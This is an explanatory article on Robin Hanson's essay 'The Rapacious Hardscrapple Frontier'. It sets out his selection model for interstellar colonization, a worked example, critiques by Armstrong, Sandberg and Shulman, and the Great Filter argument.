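# Robin Hanson's "The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier": how a race to colonize space would select for colonists living near subsistence

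## The essay and its assumptions

*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* is an essay by the economist Robin Hanson about how some of humanity's descendants may live a million years from now. It appeared in May 2008 as chapter 8 of *Year Million: Science at the Far Edge of Knowledge*, an anthology of fourteen essays that Damien Broderick edited for the publisher Atlas. Most of the contributors held doctorates or wrote for the science fiction magazine *Analog*, according to SFScope's *A review of Year Million edited by Damien Broderick* (2009). Hanson earned degrees in physics before turning to economics, and he teaches at George Mason University.

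Hanson supposes that colonists spread from Earth through the galaxy, that no authority can hold them back, and that unclaimed resources go to whoever reaches them first. He argues that after hundreds of thousands of years, only descendants of the fastest colonists remain at the leading edge of the wave, where almost everything ahead is still unclaimed, because those who stopped to build luxuries such as palaces fell behind. Life at the leading edge is therefore close to subsistence, with nearly all resources going to survival and the next round of expansion.

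The title calls the colonists rapacious because they strip each place they settle as fast as they can and ignore what becomes of it after they leave. "Hardscrapple" is an unusual spelling of "hardscrabble", which Merriam-Webster defines as getting a meager living from poor soil. Dictionary.com traces the second half of "hardscrabble" to "scrabble", in the sense of scratching or clawing. Hanson instead opens with an online definition by Alix Paultre, who derives the word from scrapple, a dish made from whatever remains of the pig after the ham and sausage. This etymology looks wrong, though a meal of leftovers does suit a life without luxuries.

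### The forecast

Hanson estimates "at least a 5 percent chance" that his package of assumptions will apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years. The estimate is for the assumptions, from which he infers how those descendants would live. Even if he is right, as many as 95 percent of our descendants could live quite differently. At their minimum, the two figures imply that the package applies to an expected 0.25 percent of descendants (0.05 × 0.05). He does not derive either figure, so they are best read as a considered guess. He thinks a guess this good about a time so remote would count as very successful forecasting, and that even if the assumptions fail badly, the analysis gives a simple baseline against which to compare other scenarios. On the day the book came out, he remarked in *Biting Evolution Bullets*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that no other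 contributor had offered a confidence estimate.

Hanson says that he is neither praising this world to make it more likely nor criticizing it to make it less so. "The future is just another place in spacetime," he writes. He says that whether he would welcome it depends on the realistic alternatives, since he can imagine both better and worse. He doesn't think that poverty makes the colonists' lives worthless. He compares their hardship with that of most wild animals and most humans through history, and says that the colonists, who see it as normal, can still find "value, nobility, and happiness" in their lives.

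Reviewers were unsure how to respond to this flatness. In *The Shape of Things to Come*, published in the *Wall Street Journal*, Horgan (2008) wrote that Hanson foresaw either peaceful colonists "like nice liberal Democrats" or rapacious ones. Horgan found the vicious competition fun in a retro, social Darwinian way. The reviewer for Strange Horizons, a science fiction magazine, called the chapter "oddly dry". It is dry partly because it omits much of what other futurists like to write about. It makes no argument about artificial intelligence. The colonists may have minds far larger or smaller than ours, and the reasoning holds either way. Hanson also never names the Great Filter, his own term for whatever makes it very rare for dead matter to give rise to a civilization that spreads through space, although he briefly wonders whether a wave of alien colonists could once have passed our way.

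### Looking past the end of progress

Hanson forecasts a million years ahead, although nobody can forecast fifty, because he thinks the middle distance is the hardest to predict. He begins with a short history of growth. Brains appeared about 500 million years ago and doubled in size every 30 million years. About two million years ago, the number of human ancestors began to double every 250,000 years. Farming cut the population's doubling time to 1,000 years, and industry cut the economy's to 15. He thinks the pattern of past jumps suggests that another could come within this century, after which the economy might double every two weeks. Each doubling depends on innovations that are hard to anticipate, so nobody can see more than a few doublings ahead.

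Hanson considers a time when our descendants have spent most of a million years looking for better ways to use matter and energy. By then, they have probably run into limits imposed by physics, some of which we already know. He therefore assumes that technology has nearly stopped improving and that almost everyone has the same technology. Instead of guessing at inventions, he can ask what a population does when it competes within fixed limits, the kind of question biologists answer about plants and animals.

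Hanson also limits his predictions to one subset of our descendants, those near the edge of the wave, and to certain physical facts about them, such as how long they stay in a place and how far they travel. He makes no claims about their music or languages. The choice of subset matters because, as he told the podcast host David Wright in *Robin Hanson on Distant Futures and Aliens* (2022), predicting what rich creatures will do requires knowing what they want, while for poor creatures it is enough to know what they must do to survive. On this view, the frontier of the year one million could be easier to describe than our own society fifty years from now, which will probably still be rich.

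The chapter's mathematics comes from *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a working paper Hanson wrote ten years earlier (Hanson 1998). It presents an economic model of colonists who choose how long to stay in one place, how many expeditions to launch from it, and how fast and far to send them.

### The assumptions

Hanson imagines a wave of colonists moving steadily outward from Earth, "hindered only by nature and each other". This scenario depends on two of his assumptions. The first is that neither matter nor information can travel faster than light, so colonists who are far enough apart are in practice independent of one another. The second is that our descendants have still seen no sign of intelligent aliens nearby who might block their advance. If aliens were in the way, the outcome could be decided by what happens where the two civilizations meet, which a theory about competition among one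 civilization's descendants would not cover.

Hanson then assumes that at least one resource the colonists need is highly concentrated in "oases" separated by nearly empty space. Stars are the obvious candidates, but oases could also be comets, planets, the centres of star clusters or galaxies, or even clumps of some unknown kind of dark matter. To settle an oasis, colonists send a "seed", Hanson's word for whatever starts a new colony, which might be as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship. It carries at least the information and equipment needed to turn raw material into working capital such as mines, factories and power collectors. The colony grows until it can launch seeds of its own. Hanson compares this to a plant whose seeds ride the wind from one desert oasis to the next, and he cautions readers against picturing the crewed starships of television. Because resources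 come in separate lumps, colonization proceeds in the generations that selection requires, each running from the landing of one seed to the launch of the next.

Hanson makes two assumptions that explain why colonists would not stay at home and get rich. The first is that each oasis has only a limited quantity of resources that anyone can use quickly, so a colony that wants more soon must settle more oases. The second is that there are few economies of scale across oases, meaning that neighbouring oases gain little in productivity by developing together. His argument depends heavily on this second assumption, and he acknowledges that in recent times economies of scale have allowed people far behind the frontier to compete very well with the people on it. He simply assumes that they will not do so in the future.

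The computer scientist Robert Bradbury, writing in the same anthology, takes a different view. He expects our descendants to surround the sun with nested shells of computing machinery, because a compact computer wastes less time on sending signals, and to care about distant stars mainly as things to watch or as stores of material. Hanson replied on his blog that he knew of no selection calculation that pointed to such a drive towards central computing. The reply is fair, but it does not rule out the possibility. If size did bring large gains, a rich centre might be able to build tougher and faster seeds than any lone oasis could launch, and these later seeds might then take over the frontier.

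Hanson also assumes that the cycle from seed to seed is destructive, in that nobody can quickly reuse the resources a colony consumes in it. Arriving first is therefore a large advantage, and those who come later must make do with what the first colonists could not use or did not want. If the resources renewed quickly, a slow colonist would find an oasis as good as new, and falling behind would matter much less.

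Hanson assumes that travel between the stars is neither too hard nor too easy. Humanity survives and within half a million years can send seeds across several light-years, since otherwise there would be no wave of colonization. But no seed can leap a million light-years in a single voyage, which would end the race in one step. Most seeds perish on the way, and the risk grows with distance, so the quickest way to go very far is to stop often and rebuild. Hanson adds two smaller assumptions about the route. Earlier seeds do little to clear a path for later ones, so followers gain little by traveling behind the leaders. Colonists can also see far ahead and recognize what they see, so they have little need to wait for others' reports.

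Finally, Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need to have a good chance of taking it. A seed that has crossed interstellar space arrives with very little, while the colony it meets can draw on a whole oasis. If conquest were worthwhile, the best strategy might be to let others do the settling and then rob them, and the winners would be the best fighters. Under Hanson's assumption, colonists instead get an oasis by reaching it first. He makes an exception for long-distance weapons, which colonists could have enough resources to use. But these would destroy an oasis without delivering its resources to the attacker, so they give colonists a reason to hide and little reason to invade. The same advantage of defence later protects the stay-put colonists, who give up the race and develop the oasis where they are.

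### The crucial era

Hanson takes seriously the possibility that a strong enough government might forbid the race to colonize space. He imagines a stable central power that for a million years keeps all colonists to nearly the same personality, meaning the same goals, strategies and habits. Each colonist would work to suppress deviation in its neighbours, its descendants and even its own future self. If colonists with this standard personality wanted to expand slowly, they would. Humans coordinate through markets and governments on a scale no other creature matches, but they have no strong planetary government, and Hanson leaves open whether our descendants will do better.

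Hanson's "crucial era" begins when competitive interstellar colonization first becomes possible. The home region still has the advantage then, provided that it is growing or innovating quickly. If a group of deviant colonists slips away while the home economy is doubling every fifteen years, as it does now, then a century later home will be about a hundred times richer and able to send a better fleet to overtake them. Once growth and innovation slow down, the pursuers' ships are much the same as the fugitives', and the fugitives have a head start.

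The centre's control weakens as the colonists get farther away, because nothing it sends can travel faster than light. Hanson gives no figures, but in an invented example where the frontier is 100 light-years away and receding at half the speed of light, a threat that travels at light speed takes 200 years to arrive. A ship at six-tenths of light speed takes a thousand years, and a ship no faster than the colonists never arrives. Even a fast weapon has to be aimed at where its target will be, and over such distances the target can dodge by moving unpredictably. Hanson writes that "the competition genie would be out of the bottle" once enough colonists, with a wide enough range of personalities, are so far away and moving so fast that neither threats nor rewards from the centre can shape what they do.

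In his blog post, Hanson grants that a strong and long-lived central government might prevent the "cosmic wildfire" of colonization, but at the risk of totalitarianism. He writes that the risk might be worth taking, "but I am far from sure". The blogger Scott Alexander later judged this trade-off very differently.

### What selection needs

Hanson expects readers mainly to ask whether evolution would decide who wins the race if nobody stops it. His answer depends on whether personalities are stable enough across generations, whether colonization lasts for enough generations, and whether personalities vary enough. Without stability, the children of fast colonists would be no faster than anyone else's. Many generations are needed because each one sorts the colonists only a little. The sorting also needs variation to act on, and the government of the crucial era would have to eliminate that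 variation to stop the race. Hanson never says how much is "enough", so the conditions are hard to check.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković doubted that such reasoning applies to advanced civilizations. He argued that filling every available niche is a consequence of natural selection, not an essential property of life or intelligence, and that beings who have left biology behind may change by some other mechanism. Hanson quotes him at length and replies that there can be genes without DNA, and selection pressure without violence or great expense. Hanson seems right about this, since anything that copies its own tendencies into its successors can be subject to selection, whatever it is made of. Ćirković has a stronger case if advanced minds freely rewrite their own goals from one generation to the next, because then the condition of stability fails.

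The theory's accuracy also depends on what colonists inherit. They might inherit fixed habits, such as launching seeds a set time after landing, with little ability to adjust when an area grows crowded. Hanson says an evolutionary analysis might then get average behaviour right but do poorly at predicting how it varies with circumstances. Alternatively, some colonists might inherit the goal of dominating the leading edge above all else, and work out how best to achieve it in far more detail than he has. Even if only one or two colonists started with this goal, a model of the best possible strategy could describe the frontier very well after enough generations of competition.

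## How the race selects the fastest colonists

### From one landing to the next

After a seed lands at an unclaimed oasis, the colony grows quickly at first because the capital it builds helps to build more. Growth slows as the colony uses up the best material. Eventually the colony turns its capital into new seeds, and perhaps into launchers to push them. Hanson suggests that the first seed to leave might be the original one, refurbished. Internal failures and collisions with stray matter destroy most seeds on the way, and faster flight increases both dangers. Any seed that survives begins the cycle again at another oasis.

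Colonists who want to advance quickly face a trade-off at every step. A colony that launches early saves time but can build only a few seeds, and a small batch cannot fly far before all of them fail. Waiting longer lets it send a larger batch across a wider gap, but its rivals may have moved on by then. Faster and sturdier seeds take more resources to build, so a colony can make fewer of them. The 1998 model combines these trade-offs to find the fastest pace that a line of colonies can sustain.

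### The model

Let R be the resources a colony can spend on seeds at launch, C the cost of one seed, and A the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive on average. The colony launches R/C seeds, and the expected number of survivors is

G = R / (C · A)

R grows with the length of the stay, C with the speed and sturdiness of the seeds, and A with the distance they fly. Let x be the distance from one colony to the next, and T the time from landing to landing, including both the stay and the flight. A lineage then advances at an average speed of x/T, and the colonists at the leading edge are those who

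maximize x/T, subject to G ≥ 1.

Without the condition on G, the fastest strategy could be one that leads to extinction. A lineage dies out if its colonies leave fewer than one successor each on average, no matter how fast its seeds travel.

Hanson first finds that G equals 1 at the leading edge, so on average only one of a colony's seeds survives to found a new colony. If colonies there could regularly leave two successors, some could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther and still leave more than one. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new leading edge, where the same reasoning would apply. The process stops only when colonists have no spare seeds left to trade for speed.

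This result holds for a flat front. On a round front, the volume ahead keeps growing, so colonists must slow down a little to let more seeds survive. This correction shrinks as the wave expands. With flights of 40 light-years, a colony 10,000 light-years from Earth needs only about 1.008 successors on average to keep the front as dense as before.

*The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) uses the same expression for the speed of a front of evenly spaced settlements: the distance of one flight divided by the sum of the flight time and the time needed to build the next probe. The model also includes the motion of stars, so if probes are slow enough, the fastest stars may carry settlers outward sooner. Range and building time are inputs to that model, whereas Hanson's colonists choose their range and length of stay, and selection acts on those choices.

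The race selects the fastest colonists whatever their motives. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), which Hanson co-wrote, similarly argues that repeated expansion by species, cultures and organizations on Earth has often selected for behavior that helps colonization, and that individual motives are mostly irrelevant. It also grants that any one civilization may have only a tiny chance of entering a phase of sustained, rapid expansion driven by such selection.

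### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Seeds fly at 0.1c, a tenth of the speed of light. A tenth of seeds survive each 10 light-years of flight, so one in a hundred survives a flight of 20. A colony can launch 100 seeds after 1,000 years, 10,000 after 1,500 years, or 100,000 after 2,500 years. Since G must equal 1, a colony with 100 seeds should aim 20 light-years away, where it can expect one to arrive.

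| Stay before launch | Seeds | Distance of flight | Time in flight | Speed of the wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 100 | 20 light-years | 200 years | 0.0167c |
| 1,500 years | 10,000 | 40 light-years | 400 years | 0.0211c |
| 2,500 years | 100,000 | 50 light-years | 500 years | 0.0167c |

A colony that waits 1,500 years before leaving beats one that waits 1,000 or 2,500. Each tenfold increase in seeds adds 10 light-years to the flight. The first two increases take 1,000 years, the next two take only another 500, and the fifth takes 1,000 more. A colony that leaves after 1,000 years misses its fastest growth, while one that stays for 2,500 spends the last 1,000 years gaining only 10 light-years.

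Because losses per light-year are constant here, the best time to leave is when the colony's current growth rate has fallen to its average rate since landing, so growth must already be slowing by then. Hanson infers that if the first colonists follow a similar strategy, they will not leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth there slows, reversing the historical trend towards faster growth.

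Sturdier seeds are very valuable. If a colony could halve the loss rate, so that losses rose tenfold every 20 light-years, it would need 100 seeds instead of 10,000 to cross 40 light-years. It would do just as well even if each seed took 100 times the resources to make. The advantage is greater for larger batches, because halving the loss rate cuts the necessary number of seeds to its square root. In Hanson's example, a trillion plain seeds are worth a million that are twice as penetrating, or a thousand that are four times as penetrating.

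Suppose a colony waits 1,500 years but spends 10 percent of its resources on luxuries. It can launch only 9,000 seeds, which shortens its flights from 40 light-years to about 39.5. Its lineage is less than 1 percent slower than its rivals. But over a million years, as the front travels about 21,000 light-years, the lineage falls about 190 light-years behind, or nearly five flights. If it flew the full 40 light-years to try to keep up, each colony would leave only 0.9 successors on average. After 100 generations, or 190,000 years, the lineage's numbers at the leading edge would shrink to about 0.003 percent of what they were.

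Selection may eliminate large luxuries, but it has almost no effect on very small ones. A lineage that spends a millionth of its resources on luxuries falls only about 0.002 light-years behind in a million years, roughly a hundred times the distance from the Earth to the sun. Luck in where and when seeds land would matter far more than that gap. The researcher Carl Shulman later raised a similar objection.

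### Subsistence at the frontier

Subsistence here describes how colonists divide their resources, so colonists living near it can still be enormously wealthy. A colony about to launch may own more machinery than humanity does today, but it needs nearly all of it for growth and seeds. An activity is a luxury if giving it up would speed up growth or travel. Music could survive if it made colonists work better, or if it used almost no resources.

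Colonists are poor because they can turn any surplus into speed, and those who use their surplus this way displace the rest. Each colony leaves one successor, but that alone is not enough to make colonists poor, since the same is true of any population of constant size, rich or poor.

Leading-edge colonists also have to tolerate risk, because nearly all their seeds fail. Losses from engine failures and stray rocks average out over many seeds in many places, so colonists can accept them. Hanson expects colonists to be more wary of dangers common to a whole region, which do not average out. He also imagines that small differences in strategy, hardly noticeable to us, could matter greatly to the colonists. Groups might build identities around these differences and obsess over whether success came from luck or quality.

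### Falling behind

Chance eventually pushes most colonists off the leading edge. According to Hanson, what happens next depends on how intense the race has been. After a moderate race, the area just behind the edge contains both unlucky colonists with fast strategies and others with slightly slower ones. He thinks an intense race is more likely, and it would favor lineages that respond well to setbacks. These lineages may later move forward again by chance, while those that give up too easily disappear from the area.

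These colonists become willing to give up a reliable, moderate speed for a chance of going much faster, even at the risk of going much slower. A possible reason comes from the 1998 model, in which the value of a landing generally rises more and more steeply towards the edge, so a colonist gains more from jumping ahead than it loses from falling back by the same distance.

Colonists behind the leading edge also face crowding. In the model, Q is the chance that a seed finds its target unoccupied, and it is close to 1 at the edge and lower behind it. Colonists respond by settling poorer kinds of oasis and using more resources to find out which ones are free. They also stay longer at each stop and send more seeds, which fly more slowly and less far. These responses are sensible, but the average lineage still falls farther behind the edge in each generation, even as its numbers grow.

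If the loss rate stayed constant, as it does in the worked example, a seed would always do better to fly on than to land in a crowd, so no seed would ever land. In Hanson's account, seeds stop only once the loss rate has begun to rise.

Crowding gives neighbours a reason to cooperate. Hanson suggests that a very intense race might produce "threads", groups of colonists and their descendants who occupy a path through space that ends at part of the front. Members of a thread would avoid sending seeds to the same oasis and would keep out predators and outsiders, so they would face congestion only at the thread's surface. Threads that performed better would slowly take over more of the front. Hanson does not model this, and the 1998 paper leaves coordination among colonies to future research. If he is right, a ruthless race could reward extensive cooperation, as long as it helped the group keep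 up.

### Evidence from expanding populations

Biologists have tested a similar mechanism on a much smaller scale. In *Rapid evolution accelerates plant population spread in fragmented experimental landscapes* (2016), Williams, Kendall and Levine let *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small plant common in laboratories, spread along rows of pots. They started each row with equal shares of 14 genotypes, which differed in traits such as height and how far their seeds traveled. In some rows, each generation grew from the seeds of the last, so the population could evolve. In others, the researchers replaced each generation's seedlings in every pot with an equal number drawn at random from the original stock, which stopped any genotype from building up at the front.

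After six generations, the evolving populations had spread 11 percent farther than the others where the pots stood side by side, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Where the gaps between pots were 12 times the average dispersal distance, they had spread three times as far as the others. The second result is more relevant to Hanson because wide gaps also separate his oases. But part of that gain probably came from competition within pots. The plants crossed the gaps from crowded pots, where genotypes that competed well with their neighbours produced more seeds. That advantage would not help a lone colony at the leading edge, which has no such neighbours.

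Evolution at a front can also lower a population's growth rate. Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017), in *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, let flour beetles spread through 60 chains of connected boxes for eight generations. In some chains they shuffled the beetles every generation, so that good dispersers could not collect at the front. The unshuffled populations spread 6 percent faster. Descendants of the beetles at their front dispersed more readily, but had a growth rate 9.9 percent lower than descendants of the shuffled beetles. The researchers favor "gene surfing" as the explanation for the lower growth rate. Because only a few beetles start the population in each new patch, harmful genes can become common by chance and travel with the front.

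Chance played an even larger role in a similar experiment with bean beetles. Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, found that evolving populations spread 8.9 percent farther over ten generations than non-evolving ones, but their speeds had 41 times the variance. The two slowest populations were evolving ones. Being at the front is therefore weak evidence of having the best strategy, at least after so few generations.

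Evolution had the opposite effect on the plants, making their spread more predictable. Ochocki and Miller suggest that this is because the plants effectively reproduced without sex, so the fastest lineage could take over the front intact, whereas beetles mix their genes every generation. Colonists who copy themselves would be more like the plants, which helps Hanson's case. The comparison is loose in other ways, because selection in the experiments mostly acted on variation that was there from the start, in organisms that cannot plan. Hanson's argument depends on variation persisting, or continuing to arise, over far more generations, and his colonists may foresee the race and prepare for it.

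*Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013) reports simulations closer to Hanson's subject, in which civilizations with random strategies spread through an artificial Milky Way. Some were "parasitic", like species that breed fast and exhaust their surroundings, and others were "mutualist", like species that breed slowly and spare them. The parasitic strategies eventually won if interstellar colonization was fast enough. Otherwise the mutualists did better, much as slow breeders do on remote islands. According to the paper, the necessary speed would be hard to reach because of the energy required, so mutualists will probably dominate the galaxy.

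### Long jumps

Selection of this kind needs many generations, but colonists may be able to fill the galaxy in very few. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a civilization that takes Mercury apart to build solar collectors around the sun, then uses the power to launch self-copying probes directly at every galaxy within reach. In the main design, the copying machinery weighs 30 grams, and the launches use no more than about six hours of the sun's output. Each probe that arrives builds solar collectors and sends probes to nearly every star in its galaxy at once. Two or three stages are enough to reach every star.

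The two researchers, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, apply this to Hanson's model. They say that it presupposes short jumps, which give colonies many generations to drift towards fast and wasteful expansion. With only two steps between the original culture and its last descendants, there is little time for drift, and the founders could more easily control the whole project. In the worked example, a lineage that spends 10 percent on luxuries and still keeps pace retains 81 percent of its numbers after two generations, but practically none after the 500 or so that fit into a million years of short hops.

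The disagreement is mainly about the loss rate. In Armstrong and Sandberg's formula, as in Hanson's case of constant losses, the number of probes needed grows exponentially with distance. But they estimate such a low danger that about 31 probes, flying at 99 percent of light speed, would be enough for one to cross some 13 billion light-years. If losses barely rise with distance, the best strategy in Hanson's own model is to fly as far as possible in a single trip, so there is no long series of generations. He excludes this case by assuming that no seed can reliably leap a million light-years.

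Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that dust is among the weakest points of their design. They say that if large grains were ten times as common, reaching galaxies beyond our local group would become problematic. Dust is also much denser inside galaxies, where Hanson's race begins, although probes could fly more slowly there. But the objection could succeed even with jumps inside a single galaxy. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so crossing it would take 2,500 flights of 40 light-years but only ten flights of 10,000.

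Stopping to gather resources can still get colonists to their destination sooner. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, compares two groups racing to a destination 200 light-years away. One has 80 percent of a solar system's resources, flies straight there at 0.83c and takes 240 years. The other could initially reach only 0.55c, but it gathers resources from its neighbourhood before launching at a higher speed, and arrives after 214 years in total. It wins only if it gathers for between 7 and 40 years. As in Hanson's model, a well-timed pause saves more time than it takes. But one pause does not restore the hundreds of generations that his selection effect needs.

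### The price of speed

Sandberg also asks how much mass a race would burn. If a group puts a fraction f of its mass into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them, the probes reach a speed of v = c√(1 − f²). Burning half the mass gives 0.87c, and burning 90 percent gives 0.995c. A probe that must carry its own fuel for braking requires burning even more. Sandberg's formulas for an ideal rocket give the following amounts for a journey of 10,000 light-years.

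| Speed | Launch energy, as a multiple of the energy in the payload's mass | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99c | 86 | 10,101 years |
| 0.999c | 955 | 10,010 years |
| 0.9999c | about 9,900 | 10,001 years |

Each further nine takes about ten times as much energy as the last and saves a tenth as much time. Colonists who merely wanted to settle the galaxy soon would have little reason to use the extra energy. In a race, though, arriving a year before a rival may win a whole oasis, so colonists may still have reason to burn more energy even when it saves little time.

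Flying faster also doesn't shorten the stops. In the worked example, colonists spend 1,500 of every 1,900 years at an oasis. If their seeds flew at almost the speed of light with the same losses, the wave would advance less than a quarter faster. Halving the loss rate instead, so that the same batch could cross 80 light-years, would speed it up by about 65 percent. Colonists in such a race would often do better to put resources into sturdier seeds than into faster ones.

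Dust and radiation also set a practical speed limit, beyond which extra fuel is useless. Sandberg calculates that colonists could reach this limit by harvesting a region that is small compared with the space they later settle. He concludes that racing for speed need not waste a significant share of reachable resources, with two exceptions. Colonists might send huge numbers of probes along a route so dangerous that very few survive. They might also launch extra probes once nobody can fly any faster, as "lottery tickets" that each have some chance of beating a rival.

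Hanson's colonists are close to the first exception, since they launch many seeds so that one gets through. The loss rate therefore affects how many generations there are and how many resources the colonists use. If space is deadly, they must send large batches and stop often, which uses more resources and gives selection time to work. If space is fairly safe, a few probes can go most of the way at once, and the race may be over before selection has changed the colonists much.

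## What the wave leaves behind, and what the silent sky shows

Most settled territory lies well behind the leading edge. In the worked example, the edge is about 21,000 light-years from Earth after a million years, and the outermost 1,000 light-years make up only about 9 percent of the disc colonists have crossed. So whether the race ruins the future depends more on what happens to a region after the edge passes than on life at the edge.

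### The burnt wake

If every colonist cared only about the race, those far behind would not settle for slow growth at a poor oasis, because slow growth would never get them back to the front. Hanson concludes that they would abandon the region. They would leave behind the wreckage of failed seeds, empty colonies at most oases, and very little of the material that supports rapid growth. He compares this to the aftermath of a wildfire, which turns the kindling to ash but goes out before it consumes the tree trunks.

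The wave could leave most of a solar system's mass unused. A colony in a hurry wants whatever it can turn into seeds during its stay, and it has little use for the light a star will give off over billions of years. The sun holds more than 99 percent of our solar system's mass, so colonists who stripped every planet and asteroid but left the sun alone would use less than 1 percent of that mass. "Burning the cosmic commons", Hanson's phrase for using up unclaimed resources in the race, might then destroy only the most convenient resources. Colonists who could quickly turn a whole star into launch energy would use up the stars too.

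Even a pure racer might leave some capital and colonists behind. In the 1998 model, a colony that is falling back loses less from each additional year of delay, so it gains by keeping a little capital growing and launching a few more seeds later. Hanson adds that chance will strand some colonists, and that others may be part of equipment that cannot move, such as seed launchers. But those left behind still have a racer's preferences, so if the exodus has slowed local growth, they want to leave as soon as possible.

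### Those who stay put

The 2008 essay adds stay-put colonists to this picture. A lineage can devote a tiny share of its resources to them, at oases already far behind the edge, and remain competitive for a very long time, as the one-in-a-million case in the worked example suggests. Selection therefore acts against stay-put colonists "only weakly", and Hanson thinks some are likely to exist.

The colonists who stay behind have a large effect on the region relative to the resources they use. If a few remain at every occupied oasis, all of these oases soon become well developed. If they remain at only a few oases, those eventually send out seeds and fill the gaps, which takes only a bit longer. Either way, the burnt region becomes "lively and full".

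Because defence is cheaper than conquest, whoever develops an oasis first can keep it indefinitely. The mix of colonists in a region thus depends on who passed through and on how often each type left settlers behind. If p is a type's share of the leading edge as it passed, and s is the fraction of its oases where it left settlers able to hold on, then

the type's share of the region = p · s / (the sum of p · s over all types).

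Suppose one type makes up 99 percent of the leading edge and leaves settlers at one oasis in a million, while another makes up 1 percent and leaves them at one in a thousand. The second type ends up with about 91 percent of the region because, although both were fast enough to reach it, the second was more inclined to stay.

The race hardly selects for or against that inclination, so Hanson calls the resulting ways of life "somewhat arbitrary". They might be generous or cruel, crowded or nearly empty. He does note one pressure to stop earlier, since colonists who do can claim more of the deserted oases around them. Local selection may also favor some settlers over others in the long run, but he does not try to work out which.

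### Racing first and living later

Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that colonists can compete without sacrificing their values. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that begin to expand at about the same time. The "Locusts" want only to expand as fast as possible. The "Eudaimonians", named after the Greek word for flourishing, want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Eudaimonians would lose if they stopped to do this at every oasis, but they can race as hard as the Locusts until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then start building.

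The main drawback of this plan is that probes must carry instructions to change their behavior later. A probe already needs an artificial intelligence, star maps and a vast library of technical information, so Shulman supposed that the extra instructions might add a billionth to its storage. Storage is only a small part of the probe, so they might slow it by a trillionth. The Eudaimonians would then fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts over 10 billion light-years, much less than the difference luck would make.

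That penalty is too small to decide the race, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, and only those within a few billion light-years remain accessible. With endless space to colonize, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind after a trillion trillion light-years, and the Locusts could enclose them and take almost everything.

Shulman also doubted that the Eudaimonians would gradually turn into Locusts. Computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors, which makes mutation many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things. This seems right for accidental errors, such as those caused by stray radiation, but deliberate changes by the Eudaimonians' own engineers are harder to rule out. The instructions do nothing for hundreds of generations, so a colony that rewrote its software to gain speed could drop them without immediate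 harm.

Hanson replied in the comments that the plan could work. Colonists who controlled a large fraction of the initial frontier could control a large fraction of the unburned resources at the end. But they would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use an oasis for their own purposes only once it was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control, and he pointed Shulman to the essay's section on staying behind. One reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

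The two positions are close. Stay-put colonists show that a competitive lineage can divert a small share of its resources and still inherit a lot, and Shulman's Eudaimonians do so on purpose. If this argument is right, the outcome depends mostly on who starts the race and what they intend, because the race favors Locusts only slightly. The prediction of life near subsistence would then hold at the leading edge, where Eudaimonians live just as Locusts do, but it would be a poor forecast for the much larger space behind.

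It also holds for whatever the racers burn. Well-meaning colonists must match their rivals' waste while the outcome is still in doubt. Shulman expected them to cut back as unclaimed oases ran out, since nobody gains by burning the last ones. Sandberg found that powering the expansion takes only a small share of reachable resources, but he warns that if groups lose contact before agreeing on good ground rules, conflict afterward could push them into using resources early. He cites an argument that most of the value of resources lies in using them in the far future, so using them too soon could make them worth 10³⁰ times less.

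### The Great Filter

If colonization is so powerful, the absence of colonists from elsewhere needs explaining. *The Great Filter* (Hanson 1998) lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that spreads through the universe: a suitable star system, something that reproduces (such as RNA), simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and a "colonization explosion". Although there are about a billion trillion stars, no star system in the observable past appears to have completed the sequence, so at least one step must be far less likely than it looks.

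Hanson worries about where that step lies. If it is behind us, for example in the origin of life, our prospects may be good, but if it is ahead, something stops nearly every civilization like ours from expanding and will probably stop us too. He would therefore count the discovery of independent life elsewhere as bad news, because it would show that the early steps are easy and that more of the Filter would lie in the later ones.

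The speed of evolution on Earth cannot settle the matter, and Hanson uses an analogy to explain why. Someone has an hour to open five locks in order, by trial and error. The later locks are so hard that success is extremely unlikely, but Hanson considers only the rare cases in which all five open in time.

| Lock | Usual time to open | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
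| 1 dial | 0.6 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| 2 dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |

When all the locks are picked in time, the last one takes about as long as the one before it, even though it is ten times as hard. Similarly, we could only be here to look at the fossil record if every step had succeeded in time, so a step that took 300 million years might normally take 30 billion years or far longer. Hanson uses the spacing of major changes in that record to estimate that there were seven to nine hard steps. He takes nine and adds two more hurdles, getting the right sort of planet and surviving the near future. If each of the eleven cut the odds by a factor of 100 on average, the combined factor would be 10²², enough to account for 10²¹ silent stars.

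### Would anyone expand?

The argument assumes that somebody would expand if they could. Hanson says a few would be enough, even if most preferred to stay home. When imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, Europeans explored instead. The frontier argument strengthens this premise, because those who stay home have no effect on the leading edge. Lack of interest can explain the silent sky only if nearly every lineage in nearly every civilization loses interest and never regains it.

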